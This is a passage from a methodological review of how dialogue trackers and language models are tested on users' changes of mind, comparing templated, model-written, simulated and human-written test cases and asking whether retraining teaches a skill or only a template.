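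Repair rates are similar in other collections of speech. *Processing Self Corrections in a speech to speech system* reports that nearly 21% of turns contain a repair in Verbmobil, where speakers arrange appointments and plan trips. *Speech Repairs, Intonational Boundaries and Discourse Markers* reports 23% for the Trains corpus. The rate in Trains rises to 54% for turns of at least ten words and 70% for turns of at least twenty, so a test made of short messages is likely to contain fewer corrections than natural speech.

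These figures provide little evidence about Kim and colleagues' scenarios, though, because they count repairs within a single turn, and many of those repairs only repeat or restart a phrase.

SMCalFlow, a dataset of written requests to an assistant that handles calendars and contacts, comes closer. According to Jakobovits and colleagues, 8.77% of its turns contain a revision. When Kim and colleagues inject a change into every test conversation, just under 12% of all turns contain one. That rate isn't far-fetched, but the injected changes all come after the goodbye, and real revisions can come earlier.

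### Hand-written checks on templated results

Some recent researchers check a templated result by writing a few cases by hand. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a stage in the training of small language models when they choose the wrong one of two names in a sentence more often than chance. The finding came from templates, so the study repeated the test on 34 hand-written sentences with varied grammar. The effect persisted, with accuracy at the worst point between 3% and 15% for the three models.

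*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports a similar success. A classifier trained on templates to identify a user's intention from a model's internal activity was right on all 23 hand-written messages, such as "just got back from my first 5k, didn't stop once". As with the templates, the model tended to recognise the intention in these messages but not act on it.

Both results are evidence that templated findings are not mere artefacts. But the samples are small, and the second study's author wrote the messages, so they could resemble the templates in ways that strangers' messages would not.

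Models have now done badly on both artificial and natural tests of corrections in speech. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) found that 22 speech models coped badly with artificial disfluencies, and it names spontaneous speech as a next step. *Mind the Pause* (2026) found that language models trained to follow instructions also lose accuracy in question answering and translation when transcripts contain natural disfluencies. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they can't show whether artificial disfluencies overstate the problem.

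Dataset designers can also let people phrase the changes themselves. *JMultiWOZ* (2024), a Japanese counterpart of MultiWOZ, gave some users a goal that included changing a detail partway through, such as the time of a reservation originally for 5 p.m. The designer still decides that a change will happen, but the user makes it in their own words during the conversation.

Asking people to reword finished templates works less well. SGD was built this way. Jakobovits and colleagues found the recorded values word for word in 93.9% of its test turns, compared with 87.3% in MultiWOZ. They found typing errors in 2.1% of MultiWOZ turns and none in SGD.

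### Test cases written by language models

A language model can write varied test cases almost as cheaply as a template can. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares such cases with human-written ones on two reading benchmarks, CondaQA for negation and DROP for reasoning about quantities. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions about the same kinds of passage, and edited passages or questions in ways that changed what the reader had to work out.

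Sixteen researchers in the field often preferred the model's work because it was simpler and followed the guidelines more closely. They judged 77.4% of its CondaQA paraphrases valid, compared with 64.5% of the human ones. But the model-written tests were mostly easier. On DROP, all five language models that Gill and colleagues tested scored 17 to 24 points higher on the model-written questions, although their ranking stayed the same.

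On CondaQA the ranking changed. The strictest score there gives credit only if a model answers the same question correctly for all four versions of a passage:

| Model | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2% | 36.4% |
| o3-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 47.7% |

Llama ranked first on the human test and last on the generated test. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 43 and 44 groups of questions, so a few answers could change the ranking. Still, a developer who used the generated test to choose a model would have rejected Llama.

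Model-written tests can be hard. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) presents a method called CHASE, whose problems were challenging for all 15 language models in its experiments. But a hard test can still rank models differently than users' real problems would.

### Simulated users

Many current tests replace the template with a language model that plays the customer for a whole conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 such simulators with 451 people. Both groups attempted the same 165 airline and shopping tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, with the same assistant.

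The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People wrote a short message in 29% of turns, whereas GPT-4o did so in 1%. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once, much as Kim and colleagues' templates do. A real customer might ask for help with "a return under Sarah", while a simulated one might give a full name, an email address, an order number and a date.

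Simulated customers were easier than people in only some respects. When GPT-4o played the customer, it switched to a different approach in 19.1% of its turns, with phrases like "On second thought", compared with 8.4% for people. These figures are approximate because Zhou and colleagues counted the switches by matching words. Still, a test built on this simulator could contain too many changes of plan. The four simulators that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the simulators' poor understanding of their instructions.

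In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated customers underestimated an assistant's success with people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. They used 18 shopping tasks from the same benchmark and grouped them by how often the assistant succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. On tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

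Some of this would probably happen in a simple rerun, because a task that fails five times in a row may have failed partly by chance. With only three tasks at each level of difficulty, one unusual task also makes a large difference. The overall averages were much closer, at 50% with simulated customers and 45.2% with people, because the errors partly cancelled out.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people attempt a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the assistants still rank in the same order. A developer could check a templated test similarly, by asking people to write a few hundred changes of mind in their own words and scoring the same trackers on both the templated and the human-written sets.

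## Whether retraining teaches the skill or the template

Kim and colleagues took the trackers' recovery after retraining as evidence that the trackers had failed only because their training data lacked suitable examples. But the trackers may have learned to handle a particular phrase without learning the underlying skill.

### The words the templates share

The templates Kim and colleagues wrote for training, validation and testing open differently. One training template begins "Oh, I need to", and one test template begins "Wait, it might be better to". But eight of the nine contain the phrase "change {domain} {slot} to {value}", and the ninth has the same phrase with "changing" instead of "change".

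The test templates are therefore barely held out. The keyword rule, which copies the value after "change" and "to", works on at least two of the three. Kim and colleagues report one combined score for all three, so readers can't tell whether the template with "changing" was harder.

The scores fit both explanations. To separate them, a tester would have to move away from the training examples in several directions. Suppose a tracker has been through retraining on sentences like "Can you change taxi leave at to 15:00?", always after the goodbye:

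| What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|
| The value | the same sentence with a time that never occurred in training |
| The wording | "Three o'clock would suit me better for the taxi." |
| The position | the user changes the time before giving a destination |
| The phenomenon | the user cancels the taxi, or no longer minds when it leaves |
| The source | real customers change their minds in their own words |

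Kim and colleagues tested the trackers on new conversations, but little else in the test was new. The replacement values came from the dataset's own list, so even those may have appeared in training. Position may matter too, since Jia and Liang's retrained reading model did badly again when they moved the distracting sentence and changed its fake answers.

### New values and new sentence structures

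In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) retrained a BERT model already trained on the inference benchmark MultiNLI, then varied one property of the test at a time. They picked two skills, dative alternation (the switch between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him") and comparing numbers. For example, a marriage that lasted more than 7 years also lasted more than 2 years, and did not last less than 5.

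They took real premises from MultiNLI, cut at least four gaps in each, and collected from crowd workers six fillings for every gap. Combining the fillings produced hundreds of sentences per template.

BERT was right on 84.7% of ordinary MultiNLI pairs but only 50.8% of the dative pairs and 39.8% of the number pairs. Rozen and colleagues then retrained it on some templates and tested it on others. With 4,000 examples, its accuracy on dative contradictions rose from almost zero to about 90%. BERT needed 10,000 examples for the number pairs, ten times the most that Liu and colleagues used for inoculation, and was nearly perfect after 100,000. Rozen and colleagues note that, by the logic of inoculation, both results would indicate a gap in MultiNLI.

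The conclusion about numbers changed when Rozen and colleagues controlled the values. They trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49, then tested it on the same templates with numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped rising. BERT did much better on the range it had trained on, and they suspect that it had mostly memorised pairs of numbers. This would have been feasible, because 20 numbers, each standing alone or after "more than" or "less than", give at most 3,600 different comparisons.

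They concluded that the model has an inherent weakness. The experiment clearly shows that the retraining taught no general rule about numbers, but it's weaker evidence that BERT couldn't have learned one. Training on only 20 numbers does little to make a model learn how numbers are ordered in general.

Changes of sentence structure gave the opposite pattern. After training on simple sentences, BERT compared numbers almost as well in complicated ones, with a gap of at most 3.2 points once it had seen 3,000 examples. On datives, it handled new verbs well, but training on simple sentences did not fully prepare it for complicated ones. So a model can pass a test with new sentence structures and fail one with new values, even though the test with new values looks easier. A tester can't assume that a model that passes one kind of test will pass the other.

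### Withholding whole constructions

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, went further and withheld entire constructions from the retraining. They suspected that inference models assume a premise implies any hypothesis built from its words. This assumption usually works on MultiNLI, where only 261 of 392,702 training examples contradict it or two narrower versions of it. To test for it, they built HANS, a challenge set with thirty sentence patterns. The premise implies the hypothesis in half of the patterns but not in the rest. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer called the judge".

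BERT answered "entailment" to nearly every HANS pair. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen then retrained it on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new examples of the same thirty patterns, and it got practically every pair right. The same retraining worked for ESIM, a recurrent network. But the decomposable attention model got only 26% right on pairs where the words overlap but the hypothesis doesn't follow. It has no access to word order, so no amount of data could have taught it to distinguish "the judge called the lawyer" from "the lawyer called the judge".

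BERT's perfect score could have meant that it had memorised thirty templates. To find out, they ran the retraining five more times, withholding six patterns each time and testing on those six. Averaging BERT's scores over the patterns gives these results:

| HANS patterns | No retraining | Retrained without the pattern | Retrained with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis doesn't follow | 12% | 56% | 100% |
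| Hypothesis follows | 98% | 73% | 100% |
| All | 55% | 64% | 100% |

The jump from 12% to 56% overstates how much BERT generalised, because it also lost 25 points on pairs it used to get right. Overall, it gained nine points on patterns it hadn't been retrained on, compared with 45 on those it had.

BERT's results on two kinds of sentence show why. When the training data contained neither kind, BERT correctly judged 100% of the time, up from 50%, that sentences like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" don't imply that the senators ran. But its accuracy on sentences like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", which does imply that the banker ran, fell from 100% to 3%. It had apparently stopped answering "entailment" for sentences of this shape, whether they began with "unless" or "because".

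BERT scored 0% on passives with a valid inference when the only passives in its training data had an invalid one, and 0% on the invalid kind when it had seen only the valid kind. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suggest that in the first case the model had learned to associate any passive premise with one answer.

They also tested BERT on an outside dataset of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. HANS has no comparatives and uses different words. HANS-style training raised BERT's accuracy on the pairs it should help with from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Some of what BERT learned carried over to a new construction, but some depended on length, as most HANS sentences are short.

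### An unused ability or a missing one

Partial transfer raises the question of what information the model had before retraining. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) offers two hypotheses about why BERT fails on HANS. Under the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, BERT's pretraining didn't give it the grammatical information it needs. Under the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT has that information but doesn't use it, because MultiNLI has too few examples that show why grammar matters for inference.

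The hypotheses predict different results from retraining. If BERT is only missing the connection, a few examples of one construction should be enough, and performance on other constructions should improve too. If BERT is missing the information, it will need many examples of each construction, and training on one will do little to improve performance on the others.

Min and colleagues took sentences from MultiNLI and swapped subject and object. From "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" they made "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labeled the pair as not entailed. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to a training set of about 297,000. The table shows BERT's accuracy on HANS pairs whose words overlap but whose hypothesis doesn't follow:

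| Construction | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clause | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Conjunction | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| Passive | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| All five | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |

Only the first row resembles the added pairs. The improvements in the next three rows support the missed-connection explanation, since 405 sentences about swapped subjects and objects can't have taught BERT how relative clauses work. Passives hardly improved, and Min and colleagues think BERT may lack the information it needs for them. Accuracy on the ordinary MultiNLI examples stayed at 84% throughout.

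These are averages over 15 training runs for each dose and 100 runs without added pairs. Repeated runs were necessary because McCoy and colleagues had found that copies of BERT trained on the same data varied widely on swapped subjects and objects. A single run before retraining and a single run after it could differ by 60 points by chance alone.

As with the withheld patterns, some of the gain came from the model answering "doesn't follow" more often. With the largest set of added examples, accuracy on overlapping pairs where the hypothesis does follow fell from 96% to 77%, and accuracy on all of HANS rose only from 57% to 62%. But the shift towards "doesn't follow" probably isn't the main explanation, because when Min and colleagues added 1,215 passive pairs all labelled "doesn't follow", accuracy on the pairs in the table reached only 39%. Adding scrambled sentences with random labels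 produced no reliable improvement.

The same two hypotheses apply to a tracker that keeps an old taxi time after the user changes it. The tracker may represent the change but not have learned to act on it. If so, retraining on a few hundred templated changes should also help it handle cancellations and changes that are worded differently. Kim and colleagues' experiment can't show whether it would, because they tested the trackers only on the kind of change used in the retraining.

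A model can also replace one shortcut with another. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) demonstrated this with an artificial task in which a small network read sequences of ten numbers. The right answer depended on whether a sequence contained a pattern, such as two identical numbers side by side. In the 200,000 original training sequences, the number 2 appeared in every sequence with the pattern and in no others, so the network could answer correctly by detecting the 2 and ignoring the pattern.

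Jha and colleagues then added counterexamples. Sequences with a 2 but no pattern taught the network to stop relying on the 2, but on average had no significant effect on whether it recognised the pattern when there was no 2. Sequences with the pattern but no 2 helped more. With up to about 2,000 of them, around 1% of the training data, the network still seemed only to replace one rule about the number 2 with another. It began to use the pattern only when more of these sequences were added.

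BERT improved on several constructions with a dose of about 0.1%, so 1% isn't a general threshold. Jha and colleagues used a network with no pretraining, and added examples helped it less when the pattern was harder to detect. That fits Min and colleagues' explanation that BERT had already learned the hard part in pretraining. For a tracker, the equivalent of a new shortcut would be to switch from keeping the first value to copying whatever follows "change" and "to".

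### Holding out functions of a test suite

The HANS experiments cover one task and a few constructions. *Checking HATECHECK* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) applied the same idea to a broader set of tests. HateCheck has 3,728 test cases for systems that detect hate speech, most of them made from templates. The cases cover 29 functions, such as recognising hate phrased as a question, grouped into 11 classes, such as negation and spelling variations. They target seven groups of people.

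Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT on tweets, then on part of HateCheck, withholding one function, class or target group at a time. Accuracy improved on withheld functions and even more on withheld groups, which is unsurprising because the same templates had produced the cases for every group. Accuracy did not improve on withheld classes, and performance on ordinary tweets got worse.

The extra training taught BERT to treat spaces between letters as a sign of hate, a pattern it learned from the HateCheck test suite. One tweet politely asked for a scholarship, with a space between every letter. BERT gave a 98.5% probability that the tweet was harmless before the extra training, and only 1.4% afterwards. In HateCheck, text spaced out like this is always hateful, because the tests check whether people can use spaces to evade a filter.

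They followed this up with a general method called BELUGA. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, used the CheckList suites for sentiment analysis, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. BELUGA compares four ways of training:

1. on the original data only;
2. on the original data, then on the test suite;
3. on a mixture of both;
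4. on the original data, then on the mixture.

Each of the last three uses only a training portion of the suite. BELUGA first tests the model on new cases of functions it was trained on. Then it divides the suite into parts $U_1, \dots, U_l$ and, for each part $U_i$, trains a model on everything except $U_i$ and tests it on $U_i$. The parts can be single functions, whole classes of functions, or CheckList's three types of test (minimum functionality, invariance and directional expectation).

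The pass rate of a function is the share of its cases on which the model behaves as expected. BELUGA averages the pass rates into a suite score $s_T$ and combines it with the score on the original task, $s_{\text{iid}}$:

$$G = \frac{2\, s_T\, s_{\text{iid}}}{s_T + s_{\text{iid}}}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. A model that passes 90% of the suite but gets 4% on the original task has a $G$ below 8%, although the ordinary average would be 47%.

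For reading comprehension, the original task is SQuAD, and its score is the percentage of answers that match exactly. The other columns show $G$:

| Training | SQuAD | Practised functions | New function | New class | New type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 84.58 | 67.58 | 67.58 | 67.58 | 67.58 |
| Original, then suite | 3.82 | 7.33 | 7.04 | 6.86 | 6.60 |
| Mixture | 85.45 | 91.35 | 66.54 | 64.40 | 63.12 |
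| Original, then mixture | 83.41 | 89.82 | 68.17 | 63.54 | 62.94 |

Mixed training raised $G$ from 67.58 to 91.35 on practised functions. On functions from a new class, $G$ was only 64.40, slightly lower than without any suite training. Solving the formula for $s_T$ gives suite pass rates of about 56% before the extra training, about 98% afterwards on practised functions, and about 52% afterwards on functions from a class the model hadn't practised. A developer who tested only the practised functions would wrongly think the model had mastered the whole suite.

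Training on the suite alone cut exact matches on SQuAD from 84.58% to 3.82%, though the same model still passed about 90% of the suite. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that some models trained this way answered ordinary questions with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing. Invariance tests reward this because they check only that the answer stays the same after a small change to the input.

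The other two tasks turned out better. These are the $G$ scores with mixed training:

| Task | Original data only | Practised functions | New function | New class | New type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 72.94 | 94.15 | 90.97 | 80.07 | 71.81 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.70 | 93.98 | 77.93 | 72.63 | 75.23 |

In sentiment analysis, most of the gain carried over to new functions and about a third of it to new classes. The model's accuracy on the original film reviews barely changed, at 91.28% compared with 91.74%. So training on templated tests can improve a model's behaviour on functions the training left out.

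It is less clear that the model learned skills such as handling negation or the order of events. The sentiment suite includes many airline tweets and a neutral label, while the original data has only film reviews labelled positive or negative. Training on any part of the suite could teach a model about airline tweets and neutral answers, which would help with the other parts.

Luz de Araujo and Roth found that a model trained on one function could do worse on a closely related one than a model trained on neither, much as BERT did with the passives in HANS. For example, if Natalie is dating Sophia, then Sophia is dating Natalie, so a question about each is a duplicate of the other. But Matthew may be lying to Nicole when Nicole isn't lying to Matthew, so those questions aren't duplicates. The two functions use nearly identical templates but have opposite answers, so a model trained on only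 one tends to get the other wrong.

They don't recommend training on test suites with the methods they examined, though including the original data limited the damage. Across the three tasks and all the training methods they tried, the average score on the original task was 67.5 when the second stage used the suite alone and 88.0 when it also included the original data.

### Natural data

Success on human-written cases would be the best evidence that retraining is useful, and the results so far are mixed. Training on program-generated corrections recovered most of the performance T5 had lost on the human-written questions in DISFL-QA, but training on HateCheck made BERT worse at judging real tweets. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) reports that language models trained on 60,011 generated questions about dates and times scored between 74.6% and 86.6% on new generated questions but still had difficulty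 with natural wording.

The cause of a failure is harder to identify in natural cases than in controlled ones. If a retrained tracker misses a real customer's change of mind, the reason could be the wording, the position, a spelling mistake or an earlier error in the record, so a tester needs controlled cases as well as natural ones.

### What a successful retraining supports

How much a developer can conclude depends on how the successful test differed from the training examples:

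| The retrained model succeeds on | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| New conversations with the same key phrase | The model can learn to respond to that phrase, and the old data hadn't taught it to. |
| New values | It hasn't just memorised particular values. |
| New wording | It doesn't depend on one phrase. |
| A new position | It doesn't depend on where the training examples put the change. |
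| A related phenomenon, after a small dose | It probably had much of the ability already, and the old data gave it too little reason to use it. |
| Natural cases | The retraining helps with the problem users actually have, whatever the model learned. |

Each conclusion also needs a check on cases where the model's old answer was right. Without one, BERT's 100% on the "unless" sentences would have suggested that it understood conditionals. For a tracker, the no-change controls described earlier would provide this check.

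Kim and colleagues' result belongs in the first row. It shows that the three trackers can learn to follow an explicit request in nearly fixed wording, and that training on MultiWOZ hadn't taught them to do so. This is a gap in the benchmark, but the trackers may also be at fault. To rule that out, the retrained trackers would at least have to follow requests for changes that are worded differently from those in their training data, and preferably cancellations too.

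If the trackers failed those harder tests, the retraining data might have been too uniform. Three training templates with one shared phrase are as narrow as Rozen and colleagues' 20 numbers. To find out whether the data or the tracker was at fault, the developer would have to retrain the tracker on varied wording and positions, hold out some of each for testing, and see whether it still failed.

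## The same kind of test on large language models

Kim and colleagues could blame MultiWOZ because they knew exactly what their trackers had learned from. The training text of a large language model is far bigger and mostly unpublished, so outsiders can't count how often people in it change their minds. It surely contains many examples, since people often revise requests in emails and forums. If such a model still mishandles a changed request, a lack of examples in its training data is a weaker explanation than it was for TRADE. However, the model may have seen too few long conversations. *TurnWise* (2026) links the weak conversational results of the open model Olmo 3 to its developers' lack of attention to multi-turn conversation.

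Researchers have relied more on controls instead. They give a model the same task in several forms and see which form makes it fail.

### Splitting a task across turns

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; first version May 2025) splits ordinary benchmark tasks across several turns of a conversation. In one task, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increases the value of the house by 150%. The model has to work out his profit, which is $70,000. In the split version, the user, played by another language model, first says only that Josh sold a home and asks about the profit. The price, the repairs and the increase follow in later messages, at most one per turn, and none of these messages changes what the user said earlier.

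Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest from early 2025, on six kinds of task. On average, models lost 39% of their original score when the task arrived in pieces. These are some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time:

| Task | Original message | All the pieces in one message | Pieces spread over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
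| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |

The middle column is a control in which the model receives the reworded pieces as a list in a single message. A low score there would mean that the rewording had lost information or confused the model. Scores in this condition averaged 95.1% of the original across all 15 models, so nearly all of the loss came from spreading the pieces over several turns.

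The models mainly became less reliable. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times in each form and compared each model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 83 to 71 on good runs and from 70 to 20 on bad ones. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on that answer. This resembles an old-value error, except that the outdated value is the model's own guess.

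The scoring was generous because a model got credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation. Laban and colleagues describe the set-up as a stress test, not as a measurement of ordinary use.

Newer models still have the problem. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind CoCo, repeated the comparison on the same tasks. They found a loss of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. Laban and colleagues' scores for GPT-4o imply a loss of about 28 points, so the loss depends on the set-up as well as the model.

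Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They replaced each reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer again. The average score rose from 55.0% to 57.7%, which recovers only about a seventh of the loss. Scores rose by 22 points on calls to software tools but fell by 13 on code, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful drafts. On a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies made almost no difference, so the gain there didn't come from shortening the conversation.

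### Revised requests that end on the original task

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, published in July, added changes of mind. Their method turns an existing benchmark question into a conversation:

1. A language model extracts the goal and the details from the question, such as finding a restaurant in Brooklyn.
2. It invents a wrong value for some of the details, such as New York instead of Brooklyn, and an earlier task that could lead to the real one.
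3. A program schedules the messages so that each wrong value comes before its correction and the conversation ends on the original task.
4. The program writes most of the messages from templates, with stock openings such as "Wait, I need to correct that".
5. The benchmark's own checker marks the final answer.

In Kim and colleagues' test, a change of mind creates a new correct answer, whereas here it leads back to the original one, so nobody has to produce new answers or adapt the checker. The change also comes at a natural point in the conversation, which avoids requests after the goodbye. However, a model that has memorised the published answer could get full marks without following the conversation.

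The main test makes six changes, but only two are changes of mind. Two others add a detail and two switch to a different task. GPT 5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99.0% to 80.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on software repairs fell only from 86% to 84%. There were just 50 software tasks, so Gemini's drop amounts to a single task. For GPT 5.5, Tack and colleagues also tested the kinds of change separately:

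| GPT 5.5, accuracy in % | School mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two added details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two revised details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Revised details did little harm. GPT 5.5's score in mathematics fell by two points, or four problems out of 200, which is less than it fell when the user only added details. Its score on software repairs rose. Most of the 18.5-point fall in mathematics therefore comes from the switches of task, and the "evolving user intent" in the title covers much more than replacing one value with another.

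Three models, GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3, scored zero on the software tasks after the six changes. Tack and colleagues allowed 100 tool calls per turn, and they report that several models, including GPT 5.1, reached this limit. Fewer than 4% of calls ran or edited code, and most of the rest searched files. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 were given 200 calls per turn because they hit the limit more readily, and DeepSeek's score stayed at 76%. A zero under these conditions is weak evidence about whether a model understood the changed request.

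Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted in the mathematics conversations. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% after two switches. In another test, they restated the user's full current request in every message after the first. This raised GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries after task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. Losing track of the request seems to explain much, but not all, of the drop in accuracy.

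### One purchase in four versions

None of these conversations includes extra turns that change nothing. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) adds that control in a benchmark called Intent-Eval, which uses 414 of Laban and colleagues' tasks, split roughly equally between code, databases, tool calls and mathematics.

In one task, a chef buys 4 bags of onions. Each bag weighs 50 pounds, and a pound costs $1.50. The user asks what the chef spent and then mentions the 4 bags. At that point the conversation takes one of four courses, before the user gives the weight and the price:

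| Condition | What the user does next | Bags in force | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing extra | 4 | 4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300 |
| Neutral | asks how the number of bags enters the calculation, then why it matters | 4 | $300 |
| Retained | suggests 2 bags, then rejects the idea | 4 | $300 |
| Revised | suggests 2 bags, then accepts the idea | 2 | 2 × 50 × $1.50 = $150 |

The last three conditions each add two user messages, so their conversations are the same length except for small variations in how the simulated user gives the remaining details. The rejected and accepted changes begin with the same suggestion. The test evaluates only the model's final response.

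Chen and colleagues also wrote single-message versions. One states the original task, and another simply says 2 bags from the start, which shows whether the revised task is harder in itself. Two more state the task with 4 bags, then add the suggestion and the user's decision at the end of the same message. These are the average accuracies of eight models:

| | In a single message | Across turns |
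|---|---|---|
| Original task | 91.73% | 55.43% |
| Revised task, stated directly | 90.85% | |
| Neutral questions | | 51.00% |
| Accepted change | 85.11% | 49.88% |
| Rejected change | 84.21% | 47.37% |

Splitting the task accounts for 36.3 points of the nearly 42-point drop from 91.73% to 49.88%. The two neutral questions account for another 4.4, and the accepted change of mind adds only 1.1. About 97% of the drop therefore occurs in conversations where nobody has changed their mind. For a rejected change, the share is about 92%. A tester without controls would attribute the whole drop to the change of mind.

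Part of the loss from splitting may come from the test. On the database tasks, five of the eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and the much smaller Gemma 4 26B, got either 45 or 46 of the 107 split conversations right. Scores this close suggest a limit that has little to do with a model's ability. Missing information is unlikely to be the reason, because Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the simulated user's messages and found that 98.6% of those meant to convey a detail did so.

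### How much harm the change itself does

The 1.1-point figure could be too low, because the neutral questions can themselves lower scores. On code, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88% in the plain split conversation, 58% after the neutral questions and 88% after an accepted change. Asking a model to explain a requirement may distract it from the task more than changing the requirement does. A thank-you message would have been a better control for the effect of extra turns.

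Some effects are also larger than the average. In mathematics, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 73.8% after neutral questions, but 64.1% after an accepted change and 62.1% after a rejected one.

The effect is clearer in the single-message versions, which have no extra turns to confound the comparison. The share of wrong answers rose from about 9% when the message stated the revised task directly to 15% when it added an accepted change. The wording may explain part of this increase. In the onion task, the user says the chef bought 4 bags, asks for the cost and then adds a "last minute thought" that "The chef bought 2 bags of onions. Okay, let's do that." A reader could take that as a second purchase. No single-message version has a harmless addition, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the change from the effect of its awkward wording.

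Some mistakes are certainly old-value errors. In one conversation, Greta receives a $2,400 paycheck, puts half into retirement savings and spends 20% on a car payment. The user then raises the car payment to 21%, which leaves $696. Claude Sonnet 5 still used 20% and answered $720. GPT-5.6 Luna made the opposite mistake, using a new value that the user had suggested and then rejected. Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks, so Jairus earns $6 more. The model used the rejected rate of $0.90 for Jairus and answered $8.

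To find out how common such mistakes are, Chen and colleagues added two models, for a total of ten, and looked at tasks that a model got right in the plain split conversation but wrong after a change. After accepted changes, 31% of the 649 new errors contained the old value or requirement. After rejected changes, 60% of the 748 new errors contained the rejected one. These figures may overstate the problem, because a response can mention a discarded value without using it.

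Many of the new errors may be due to chance. After an accepted change, 649 tasks went from right in the plain conversation to wrong, but the published scores imply that about 440 went from wrong to right. For rejected changes, they imply that about 345 went from wrong to right. This fits Laban and colleagues' finding that a model's score on the same split task varies greatly from run to run. Counting only the new errors would greatly exaggerate the harm.

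Rejected changes did most damage to smaller models:

| Accuracy across turns | Original | Neutral | Accepted change | Rejected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.0% | 56.8% | 57.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 46.1% | 42.7% | 41.0% | 31.5% |

For the three stronger models, an accepted change lowered accuracy no more than neutral questions did, and a rejected one lowered it only slightly more. The smaller models lost 11 points more after a rejected change than after neutral questions. Repetition made this worse, and after four rejected suggestions in a row, their accuracy fell by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 points after four neutral messages.

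Models can also be too willing to accept a suggestion. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) presented the options in multiple-choice medical questions one at a time. At each turn, the model had to keep its answer or switch. In one version they removed the correct option, so the model should have kept answering "none of the above". On case reports from medical journals, GPT-5.2 (accessed in January 2026) did this 29.5 points less often than when it saw all the options at once. When the correct option was available from the start, its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points.

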